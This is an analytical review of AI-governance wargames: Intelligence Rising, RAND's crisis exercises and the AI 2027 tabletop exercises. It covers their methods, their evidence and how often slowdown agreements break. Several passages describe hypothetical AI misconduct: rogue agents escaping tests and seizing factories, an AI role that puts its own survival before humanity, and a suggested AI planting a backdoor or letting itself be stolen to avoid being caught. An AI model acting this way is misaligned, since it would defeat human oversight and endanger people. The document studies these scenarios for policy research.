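Transcripts need coding, which means sorting statements into categories defined in advance. Suppose that two readers separately go through 100 statements by players about whether to stay, and mark those that give Alder's departure as a reason to leave. One reader marks 20 and the other 15, and 10 of these are the same statements. They agree on 85 of the 100, which sounds good. But most statements don't mention Alder at all, so two readers marking at random at the same rates would agree on 71. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

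kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

The readers reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so they should clarify the definition and code the statements again before anyone counts them. Ideally, they also don't know what result the organisers hope for. Even a high kappa shows only that the readers applied the category in the same way, and the category may still be a bad one.

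Repeated runs need new players, because people who have seen Alder leave in turn three will expect it the next time. Players in the same run also influence each other, so ten people who watched one coalition collapse provide one observation of a collapse, not ten. This limits the statistics that a handful of runs can support.

### The evidence from Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Their evidence is the experience of three facilitators, Shahar Avin (who helped run 20 of the games), James Fox (19) and Ross Gruetzemacher (15). All three helped create the game and write the paper.

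After each game, the team encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form. The form covered the group, any changes to the format and the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages. The facilitator also ranked how strongly eleven themes had featured, including agreements between states or companies, military threats and espionage. Facilitators completed forms for 17 games (40%) and wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. For games with neither a form nor a report, the study relies on what the facilitators remembered, sometimes several years later.

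The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who hadn't facilitated any of the games, led the elicitation. He gave each facilitator a document containing their own forms. Each facilitator then independently answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The facilitators then met online, put their answers on virtual sticky notes, and sorted them into named groups. This produced twelve clusters of recurring storylines and behaviours.

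This procedure is better than having three colleagues write down their impressions, because separate lists stop the most confident person from setting the agenda and the forms preserve some details from soon after play. The study can show that certain things happened in some games and that experienced observers consider them typical, which is enough to suggest what a more controlled game should test.

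The three facilitators' views can't establish how often something happened in the games. No independent reader has coded 43 transcripts to check claims that something occurred in "most games". Memorable games probably influenced the facilitators more than dull ones, and a treaty that collapses in the last ten minutes is more memorable than one that holds. The facilitators also didn't form their views separately, since they had been exchanging lessons for years.

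The authors raise many of these problems themselves. They recruited new facilitators through their professional networks, and the three in the study are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The authors also acknowledge that people who both design and run a game push its story in particular directions, deliberately or not. They would like other teams to build and run comparable games, which would be the most useful check. A pattern that appears under different designers and umpires is much less likely to come from the beliefs of the three facilitators.

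### Who plays

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and are often very concerned about AI risk. These five games had 20 to 60 participants, while the other 38 usually had 8 to 12.

| Group that arranged the game | Games |
|---|---|
| University course | 7 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
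| Student group | 6 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least 10, more than half of the players already worked in the field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this makes the actions more realistic, which is probably true for technical matters. But government departments don't appear as a category, although half the teams in the game are governments. Most players came by word of mouth, and they tended to be young, well educated, affluent and from Europe or North America.

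These players were more comfortable as Western leaders than as Chinese ones, though the authors doubt that being confident in a role means playing it accurately. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. So when "China" signs or breaks an agreement in the game, the decision usually reflects what a Western graduate thinks China would do.

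Players who already worry about AI risk pose a particular problem for coalition research. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, and the authors admit that this could reflect the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. A player who personally fears a catastrophe may keep to a slowdown that a real chief executive would abandon. But a player who expects a catastrophe if the wrong company wins may also be quicker to leave a coalition once cheating looks likely. Over the years, players arrived knowing more about AI risk, and games came to focus more on races and coordination, so a difference between early and late games may come from the change in players.

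Officials know things that other players can't learn from a briefing sheet, such as which department would object to an inspection and how long a minister would take to reply. They are also busy, and some will defend their government's position in front of colleagues instead of exploring alternatives. In the Washington exercise, people attending a symposium on emerging technologies played agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. Recruiting at such an event is a convenient way to find informed players, but people who choose to attend may take AI more seriously than the average official.

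Students are much easier to recruit than senior officials. Forty runs of the slowdown game would need four hundred players, and no organiser will find that many officials. A practical compromise is to do most of the runs with students and a few with officials, using the same rules and dice. If the officials keep Birch in the agreement by offering a deal that no student group thought of, the student results can't be used to predict what governments would do. In every run, the organisers should assign people to roles at random and use the first questionnaire to check whether the players most worried about AI are also the ones who stay in the agreement.

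## What do players do when they act as a government in an AI crisis?

Players who act as a government in an AI crisis tend to spend much of their time working out who caused it. They also look for systems to shut down, and find that they need help from AI companies and foreign governments but have no quick way to get it. Most of the published evidence comes from RAND, which runs a large series of short exercises about such crises.

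### The "Day After" format

RAND calls the format "Day After", after the older RAND method it adapts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version in detail. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In the games about US policy, they usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

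In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set in the near future. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis takes a new direction, usually for the worse, and they go through the same steps. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first recommendation. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or soften its effects. Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from different runs.

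This is a tabletop exercise with very little adjudication. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second turn opens the same way whether a group proposes to retaliate against China in the first or proposes nothing. That makes runs easier to compare, although Smith and colleagues made small changes between theirs. It also means that players never face the consequences of a bad decision.

All the players are on the same side. If someone ran the invented slowdown game in this format, every player would be a minister in Norland, and an expert would tell them that the developer Alder has given notice that it is leaving the agreement. The ministers might recommend paying Birch, another developer, to stay. But nobody would be playing Birch, so nobody could accept the money, refuse it or ask for more. The exercise would show how Norland's ministers reach a decision and what they expect Birch to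 do, which may be quite different from what Birch's managers would do.

### The published games

In October 2025 Rich Girven of RAND wrote that his team had run 52 exercises over the previous year, using nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. The published reports cover only some of these.

| Set of games | Games | Played | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
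| Robot Insurgency | 4 | From spring 2025 | A cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | By October 2025 | A race between China and the US to build AGI |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | A Chinese AI system that shuts US spies out of Chinese networks |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | A Chinese campaign to exploit public anger about AI |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | By April 2026 | A pandemic from an AI-generated virus |
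| Five scenarios together | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Several, including Cyber Surprise and European Energy |
| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Several |
| Exercises with European officials | 3 | 2026 | Criminal use of a state-backed AI model |

These numbers add up to 79, but that probably counts some games twice. RAND's 26 games on how governments might cope with a loss of technical control, economic stability and public legitimacy include Cyber Surprise, so all six sessions in the separate Cyber Surprise report could be among them. The 26 also include European Energy, and could overlap with RAND's 17 European games, which came from some of the same months. Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Societal Warfare and Viral Uplift are not among the five scenarios used in the 26 games, so there were at least 53 different games. Most findings rest on far fewer games,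 usually between four and ten for a result about one scenario.

The four groups that played Robot Insurgency differed widely in makeup. Smith and colleagues count 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had a single official among its 12 players, while another consisted entirely of officials. All four groups wanted the same thing on several points, and that agreement is unlikely to reflect only the habits of think-tank analysts.

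### Why players need to know who did it

Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. All four groups discussed the likely culprit because the answer changed whether they wanted to confront China or work with it. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond forcefully enough to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players thought a broad coalition might be necessary, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before it spread.

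Players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Every group also wanted to shut down vulnerable systems, but players doubted that the government knew which ones to shut down or had the means to do so.

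In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. All four groups now wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. All four also considered international cooperation, including with China, vital and wished officials had set up a back channel to Beijing before the crisis.

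Players were much more hostile to China in Cyber Surprise, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on the six sessions. In that scenario, US intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs weaknesses in software. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the weaknesses disappear. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan's networks fail just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but doesn't rule out an AI system beyond its operators' control, or a third party exploiting the confusion.

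Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before that access disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", because they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. A member of a slowdown agreement might reason similarly if it believed a rival was about to gain a lasting lead, since waiting could mean losing the chance to catch up. But the players in Cyber Surprise had not signed any agreement, so their behaviour can't show whether one would have restrained them.

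The difference between these two games suggests that a government may treat the same rival as a partner or an enemy depending on whether it thinks the rival controls the AI. Whether the rival does control it may be the hardest thing to find out in the first few days. However, the scenarios also differ in many other ways, and different people played them. A better test would give comparable groups the same attack and vary only the evidence about who was behind it.

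Attribution was also slow in the seven games that RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers. In the scenario, China runs a campaign that exploits American anger about job losses and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students and academics, struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to agree on a response in time. They feared that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures would be too weak. RAND also presents as a finding that hostile messages work because people already distrust the government and AI firms. Since no player represented the public, this is better read as a belief the players held or picked up from the scenario.

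### Disagreement within one government

In the exercises, people on the same committee wanted incompatible things even though they had the same briefing. This casts doubt on the usual assumption in models of coalitions that a state is a single player with one set of preferences.

The clearest case is *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which reports on six runs of a wargame. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety would give up some of America's advantage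 for an understanding with China.

Part of the disagreement was about what AGI is. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Others worried more that such a response would destabilise relations with China.

If Norland's cabinet contained both kinds of minister, its decision to stay in the slowdown might depend on who attended the meeting. The coalition's other members would see only the decision and could easily mistake a narrow majority for a firm commitment. The exercises are a poor guide to which side would win, because RAND chose players for their experience and knowledge, and their opinions may not match a real cabinet's.

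A disaster may not unite a government behind restraint. In every run of Robot Insurgency, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend against further AI attacks, and wanted a plan to continue research during the crisis. The same committee could therefore ask for China's help in containing one AI system while hurrying to build others. An agreement to slow development would have to allow for this, perhaps by exempting defensive work, but any exemption would give members a new way to cheat.

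Two of the four groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group settled the argument, but both agreed the government would need a prepared message.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. A main question was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The participants' highest priority was better outbreak surveillance, which is useful whichever answer is right. By contrast, a coalition to limit AI models would need governments that had already decided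 such limits were worthwhile.

### Dependence on what developers disclose

In 2026 RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials acted as a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

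The officials had no agreed threshold for a crisis, so they first spent time debating whether they faced one instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. The developer had an obvious interest in playing down the risk. The government shared that interest to some extent, because acting against a company it had promoted would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset.

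This would be a problem for any coalition in which states police their own developers. If Norland had invested heavily in Birch and then found evidence of secret training, publishing the evidence would embarrass Norland as well as Birch. The other members would have to wonder whether a clean inspection report meant that Birch was complying or that Norland was protecting it.

In the second turn, a competitor releases a model that is as capable as FlowGPT but has few safety constraints. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helps much, because criminals can switch to the new model.

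Players in the American games lacked similar information. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether the company that claimed to have AGI was telling the truth, given that it had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for government support. In Cyber Surprise, they knew little about LING MAO and didn't know how far comparable American models had advanced. Many players in Robot Insurgency pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government would probably need the companies' help to analyse a rogue agent.

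These games suggest that dependence on developers is a problem well before any treaty exists. If Norland knows only what Birch reports about its training, it can't offer Sudland much reassurance. The invented slowdown game makes reassurance easier than it would be in practice, because its inspectors have a fixed chance of finding secret training whatever the developer discloses. A more realistic version could let developers decide what the inspectors see, and record how the other members react when one of them refuses to share something.

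### Missing arrangements with allies and rivals

The European officials needed cooperation with other countries, but concluded that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They had no foreign minister to negotiate with, so this was an expectation that the game didn't test. It still deserves some weight, because senior officials have a fair idea of how long several governments take to agree. But a game with foreign players might have shown a different obstacle, such as a partner that refused immediately.

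The officials also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the threat only within a small, trusted group of countries or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Sharing narrowly reduces the risk that the attackers will learn what the government knows. But coalition members outside that group would have less evidence that the others were keeping to the terms, and might wrongly suspect them of cheating.

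Players in the American games found similar gaps. In Societal Warfare, they thought the United States and its allies would respond better if they identified the attacker jointly, but that these countries lacked the mechanisms to do so. Cyber Surprise players wanted prepared plans for coordinating with allies. One Robot Insurgency group noticed that a rogue agent would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that governments needed to reach each other.

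The same gap appears with different players, scenarios and countries, which makes it one of the better-supported results of the series. But all these games used RAND's format. Their committees also had no allied representatives, who might have objected that a working arrangement already existed or explained why their government had never wanted one.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from history in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They argue that an AI crisis could make governments cooperate where persuasion has failed, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. In their case studies, this works best when institutions and expertise already exist, so they recommend drafting treaties in advance, setting up back channels and getting companies to share information with governments.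 The exercises support the advice to prepare, but give less support to the hope that a crisis will bring rivals together, because whether players wanted to help China or sabotage it depended heavily on the scenario.

### Choices, wishes and recommendations

Readers of these reports have to separate what the players chose from what they wished for and what the authors recommend. One observed choice is that every Robot Insurgency group tried to shut down infected systems. Players also wished for a reliable way to carry out a shutdown, and for backup systems in finance, food and health care. They could wish freely because the game had no budget and nobody had to give up one capability to get another.

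The format also encourages wish lists. RAND's note-takers look for key issues, missing capabilities and "playbooks" (plans prepared in advance), and they record needs that players only imply. A report based on such notes will almost certainly conclude that the government lacks capabilities and playbooks. That may well be true, but the notes would probably list gaps even for a government with excellent plans.

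Recommendations can go well beyond what happened in the games. After the Societal Warfare games, RAND recommended retraining workers, teaching people about AI, diversifying supply chains and coordinating export controls with allies. These may be good policies, but the games didn't show, for example, that retraining workers would make the Chinese campaign less effective. Similarly, Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. This is plausible, though their scenario shows how funding a developer can also make a government reluctant to confront it.

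Smith and colleagues propose testing some of the wishes in future runs, which might let players identify an attacker quickly or give them a scenario in which the government has already protected critical infrastructure. If players who knew the attacker's identity still couldn't agree on a response, better attribution would look less valuable than the first four runs suggested.

### Exercises inside AI companies

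Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by the news site Axios on 9 October, that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers were also privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone misusing a model that is already available.

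OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios to help the company prepare, and that these are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reported that many top AI researchers and executives do think a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expect one within six to 12 months. Some security specialists are more sceptical. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, and Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched".

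The companies hold these exercises in private, so outsiders can't tell whether they have rules and adjudication or are closer to planning meetings. The exercises can't show what a developer would do in a crisis, but Curi's account indicates what the executives are preparing for. Much of the planning is about educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance that regulation will pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. They assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down, but will struggle because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download open-weight models.

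Briefing legislators before a crisis could reduce the confusion that slowed the European officials. But if the companies decide what goes into the briefings, Congress will be in much the same position as the cabinets that had to ask FlowGPT's developer how dangerous FlowGPT was.

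## Do agreements to slow AI development hold in games?

Players of Intelligence Rising rarely agree to slow AI development, and when they do, at least one team usually cheats. RAND's crisis exercises couldn't test such agreements, because all the players belonged to the same government. In Intelligence Rising, teams representing the United States, China and large AI companies negotiate with each other and can break their promises. But the game rewards cheating in several ways, so it's hard to tell how much of this behaviour would carry over to real governments and companies.

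### Races and national blocs

When all research is public, companies in the game almost always start to race, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. They hire each other's researchers and favour projects that will speed up their later research. Companies close to radically transformative AI, the most advanced level in the game, tend to put off safety work until the end, then rush to catch up on it and urge governments to share the cost. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy such a system the chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about AI risk and had argued for caution earlier.

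Governments also race, in most games by backing their own companies with money, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority of games they compete directly, often after trying to take control of a company. If the US and Chinese governments both stay out, American companies tend to pull ahead, and China sometimes responds with force.

Players also divide along national lines. The people playing China and a Chinese company spend most of their turns planning together at one table, although the facilitator has introduced them as separate teams and nobody has told them to cooperate. American companies usually side with the US government, but they often want something in return, such as lighter regulation, and they act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do. The facilitators' rulings add to this contrast, since a US team that tries to nationalise a company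 may face extra dice rolls for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Most players were Westerners, so the Chinese company's loyalty may also partly reflect a stereotype.

These blocs reduce the number of independent decisions in a coalition. In the invented slowdown game, the developer Cedar and the state Sudland are separate members. If they always act together, they will also leave together, and an observer could wrongly conclude that one had followed the other.

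### Secret research and last-minute deals

In most games, teams secretly break these agreements while publicly condemning others for cheating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Microsoft signing a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continuing to advance them.

Theft makes restraint even riskier. Stealing research secrets or a model's trained parameters was among the most common actions in the games. A theft in the final turn may let a team that seemed far behind deploy advanced AI. The facilitators also noticed that building up cyber power could destabilise a game more than building up military power. They suggest this is because teams inevitably build armies in public but can often prepare cyberattacks in secret.

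In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks the leader to stop it from finishing. Players on the losing side fear an unsafe system, but they also fear that whoever deploys first will impose its values. The leader's safety work therefore doesn't protect it from attack, and the facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because a rival started a conflict near the end.

Races often lead to last-minute talks, especially when players portray the American and Chinese leaders more realistically. These talks usually fail to produce terms that satisfy both states. When teams do sign a hurried agreement, one of them often breaks it, and cyberattacks or military conflict follow in the last minutes of the game.

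Gruetzemacher and colleagues give almost no figures for how often players do these things. The nearest they come is an estimate that in about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories. For races and agreements, they describe frequency only in words:

| What happens | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies race when all research is public | "almost always" |
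| Teams deceive each other | "in most games" |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | "in quite a few games" |
| Last-minute talks fail | "usually" |
| Teams agree to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly | in "few games" |
| At least one team breaks such an agreement | "usually" |

The finding about broken agreements therefore rests on few cases. If players had made five agreements and broken four, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 28% to 99%. The team could at least publish a count for the 17 games that have forms.

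An agreement also counts as broken if even one team cheats. If four teams sign a treaty and each has an independent one-in-four chance of cheating, at least one will cheat 68% of the time. Most treaties could therefore be broken even though most signatories comply.

### What the facilitators think makes games go better

Gruetzemacher and colleagues associate the best outcomes with players who recognise the size of the problem early, build trust over several game years and then sign a treaty with rigorous verification of both states and companies. Games also tend to go better when teams pause before developing AGI or its equivalent, although the facilitators acknowledge that this caution may be less realistic.

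The facilitators came to think that a treaty often also has to guarantee each state's autonomy, because a state that expects to survive its rival's victory has less reason to attack. Such a guarantee is hard to enforce. For example, China might promise to let Western states build their own radically transformative AI if it develops the technology first, but once it has the technology, it may no longer need to keep the promise. The facilitators suggest building safeguards into the AI systems themselves and having outsiders check that they are there, which would require states to open up their most sensitive projects to an unprecedented degree.

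Nationalisation can make an agreement easier to carry out because a government that controls its companies can make promises on their behalf. The facilitators think nationalisation combined with international agreements offers the best chance of success. Only a small number of games had this combination, and even in those, deception could destroy the agreement.

The facilitators are more confident in verification than the evidence justifies. Players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, so there were few chances to see whether audits work. The rules also have the facilitator tell signatories, during the optional defection check, that cheating will be harder if the teams have put more effort into verification. If fewer teams then cheat, they may be responding to that hint.

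The effects of early action and trust are also hard to judge, because players who are inclined to cooperate may sign early, trust each other and keep their promises. In that case, signing early isn't what makes the agreement last. The organisers could test this by starting some randomly chosen groups with a treaty already in force. Early action can also fade, as in some games where governments acted strongly on safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals.

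### One agreement from start to finish

Five people played one well-documented run online, two of them as the United States and one each as China, Alphabet and Tencent. One of the study's three facilitators ran it. He and three of the players later published their own accounts.

China's player had played before and expected the others to be kind people who wanted a safe ending. From the first turn, China secretly built up its cyber power, because a three-point lead held for a full turn would win the game.

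The US team first proposed that everyone publish their safety research. The proposal grew into the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where much of the negotiation happened. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all four would stop most research into new capabilities. The full agreement took six game years to reach. During that time, American and Chinese ships clashed off Taiwan, but the conflict cooled quickly because the agreement required peace.

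The agreement had no arbiter and gave the governments no assurance of oversight. It also left out companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, which continued their research. Alphabet and Tencent tried and failed to persuade them to stop. Hurried drafting created another gap. An early draft committed China to a ban on hacking and the loss of one point of cyber power, but China's player left that line out of the revision, and the American player signed the revision without noticing.

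A few turns later, China was close to winning on cyber power. To prevent this, the US team privately agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons, which breached the agreement. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. The player feared that an outside company would get there first and thought Alphabet had done the most safety research. The player had wanted to keep this work secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, so everyone saw it.

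The US team had already used both of its actions for the turn and had about two minutes to respond. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, leaving the company with one unit of AI talent. The US team tried to join a new Chinese-led coalition, but Congress failed to pass the necessary bill. Alphabet's attempt at AGI failed, and the American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. China's coalition survived, spent years checking the safety of its advanced AI, deployed it successfully and used it to establish Chinese rule over the world.

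In the summary, the facilitator blames Alphabet for breaking the agreement "unilaterally", but the American player's account shows that the US government, which had led the negotiations, had already agreed to a smaller breach. Facilitators may have missed similar private deals in other games.

This agreement had several weaknesses, and a single run can't show which was decisive. Outside companies were still advancing, China was about to win, the ban on hacking had disappeared from the text, and one player had misunderstood the rules. If Alphabet had succeeded in hiding its research, China might not have attacked when it did.

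China's years of safety checks also seem to conflict with the finding that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators may not have counted this delay, because by then China had no serious rival. If so, the finding describes how players behave in a race but provides little evidence of how careful they would be without one.

### Do the rules encourage cheating?

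Players have less reason to keep a promise as the end of a game approaches. Suppose that cheating gains a team 1.5 points immediately but loses it one point in every later turn, because the others stop cooperating. Suppose too that the players think a session is equally likely to last four, five or six turns. In turn one they expect four more turns on average, so cheating would lose a team four points and isn't worthwhile. In turn three it would lose two. In turn four they expect only one more turn on average, so a team that cheats gains more than it loses. Cheating becomes worthwhile only because fewer turns remain, since the teams' trust in each other and the value of AI haven't changed.

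Real rivals may also face something like a last turn. A state that expects advanced AI to put it beyond retaliation has little to fear from breaking a promise just before deploying it. In Intelligence Rising, the technology usually arrives as the session ends, so either event could explain why players defect in the closing minutes. Designers could test this by having the technology arrive halfway through the session and continuing for several turns. If players still broke their agreements just before it arrived, the end of the session would probably not be the reason.

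The victory conditions also encourage racing. In the Singapore Agreement run, nothing in the game rewarded cooperation, and the American player wanted to cooperate only because it seemed appealing. The player realised that a Chinese victory would be better than a disaster for everyone, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. The player later asked for a version that all the teams could win together.

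Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that players can be expected to deceive each other in a zero-sum game, but reply that real rivalry over AI is also intense, because the possible gains in money, power and control tempt every powerful actor to treat AI development as a race. That is a good reason to include rivalry in the game, but a weaker reason to leave out a shared victory, because real governments would also benefit if they all avoided a catastrophe.

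They also cite the deception in their games as a reason for rigorous audits of AI companies. Deception between players under zero-sum rules can't show how much the real world needs audits, though they may well be a good idea. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) goes further and presents the project as validating fears that runaway competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe AI. But the designers built the tendency to race into the game, so its results can't independently confirm those fears.

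The rules on secrecy make cheating easy to attempt. A team can hide a research project by telling only the facilitator, whereas a real company would have to trust many employees not to talk. The designers reasonably argue that AI research has become much more secretive in recent years and that a game without secrets would be misleading. The facilitator of the Singapore Agreement run thought Alphabet was unrealistically open and should have done the research in secret, with dice to decide whether it stayed hidden. He admitted the move had caught him off guard.

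### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, also runs tabletop exercises. Their rules differ from those of Intelligence Rising, so they provide a partial check on it. In AI 2027, AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve themselves, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity, which depend on choices by the American and Chinese governments and other influential groups.

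In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an exercise with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented the whole AI safety community. A member of the AI 2027 team led it. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in the scenario. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice determined its values. It had to put its own survival before the good of humanity, though it wasn't evil.

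In Intelligence Rising, only rival governments and companies break agreements to slow AI development. In this game, a player also controls the AI, which is not a party to the agreement but may want it to fail and can advise the leaders who decide whether to keep it.

One participant published an account of two versions of the exercise. In the first, "Plan A", the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, the pause succeeded, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the unusually worried and competent one, while the other governments and the companies behaved as the players expected real ones to. China couldn't secure a pause, and the AIs won easily.

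The participant attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and would probably win a race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China therefore had good reason to accept almost any pause that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't share its fears. Even Brazil, an economic partner of China, wouldn't support the proposal because it feared opposing the United States.

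The successful pause shows that an agreement can hold in a game, but it is weak evidence about whether a real American government would seek one, because the scenario included a president who wanted it. The failure in "Optimal China" is more informative, because China's concern and competence weren't enough to get the leader of the race to negotiate. Still, this is one person's comparison of two runs. The organisers replied that China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier, and said they would like to try again. China also had little time, because the exercise began about nine months before superintelligence.

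Outsiders can't easily check such accounts. The participant followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what happened in a meeting but not who took part, so they didn't reveal their own role or name the other players. Readers can't tell whether the person playing China was a specialist on Chinese politics or an AI researcher.

The exercises also helped to shape AI 2027. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists wargames among the influences on the scenario, along with trend extrapolations and expert feedback. A secondary source, a teaching guide also titled *AI 2027*, gives the number as roughly 25 tabletop exercises. Later exercises took their starting point and the speed of AI progress from the finished scenario. Similar stories from these exercises may only reflect the shared assumptions, so they don't make the scenario more likely.

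Wargames can also miss options that the players don't think of. A reader asked why the AI in the scenario's slowdown ending did so little when it was about to be caught. It could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, for example, or let a competitor steal a copy of it. One of the scenario's authors answered that nobody had tried this in the team's wargames, but that the players might have lacked the imagination. Similarly, a real government may find a way to keep a coalition together even if no group of players has.

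Other groups can reuse the format. In *AGI Animals Wargame*, Sentient Futures ran the exercise once without changes and then adapted it to explore the future of animal welfare. The adapted version had four rounds in three hours, with roles for governments, AI companies, farming businesses and campaigners. New organisers are useful because they bring different players and make different rulings, but they would have to keep the original subject to check the findings about pauses.

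### RAND's Tsunami

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about relations between states as AGI arrives and spreads, in which national leaders have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Intelligence Rising usually ends with a dice roll soon after a team builds AGI. Because Tsunami continues into deployment, it is better suited to studying whether the first state to develop AGI would keep a promise to share the benefits or respect its rivals' autonomy. RAND describes the game as a way to explore and begin to understand uncertainties, a more modest aim than measuring how often agreements fail.

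### Broken promises and open exits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns defection, and open withdrawal hardly appears. One likely reason is that the defection check in Intelligence Rising doesn't offer teams a third choice of leaving. Teams also have little to gain from leaving openly when they can keep the treaty's protection and do the research in secret.

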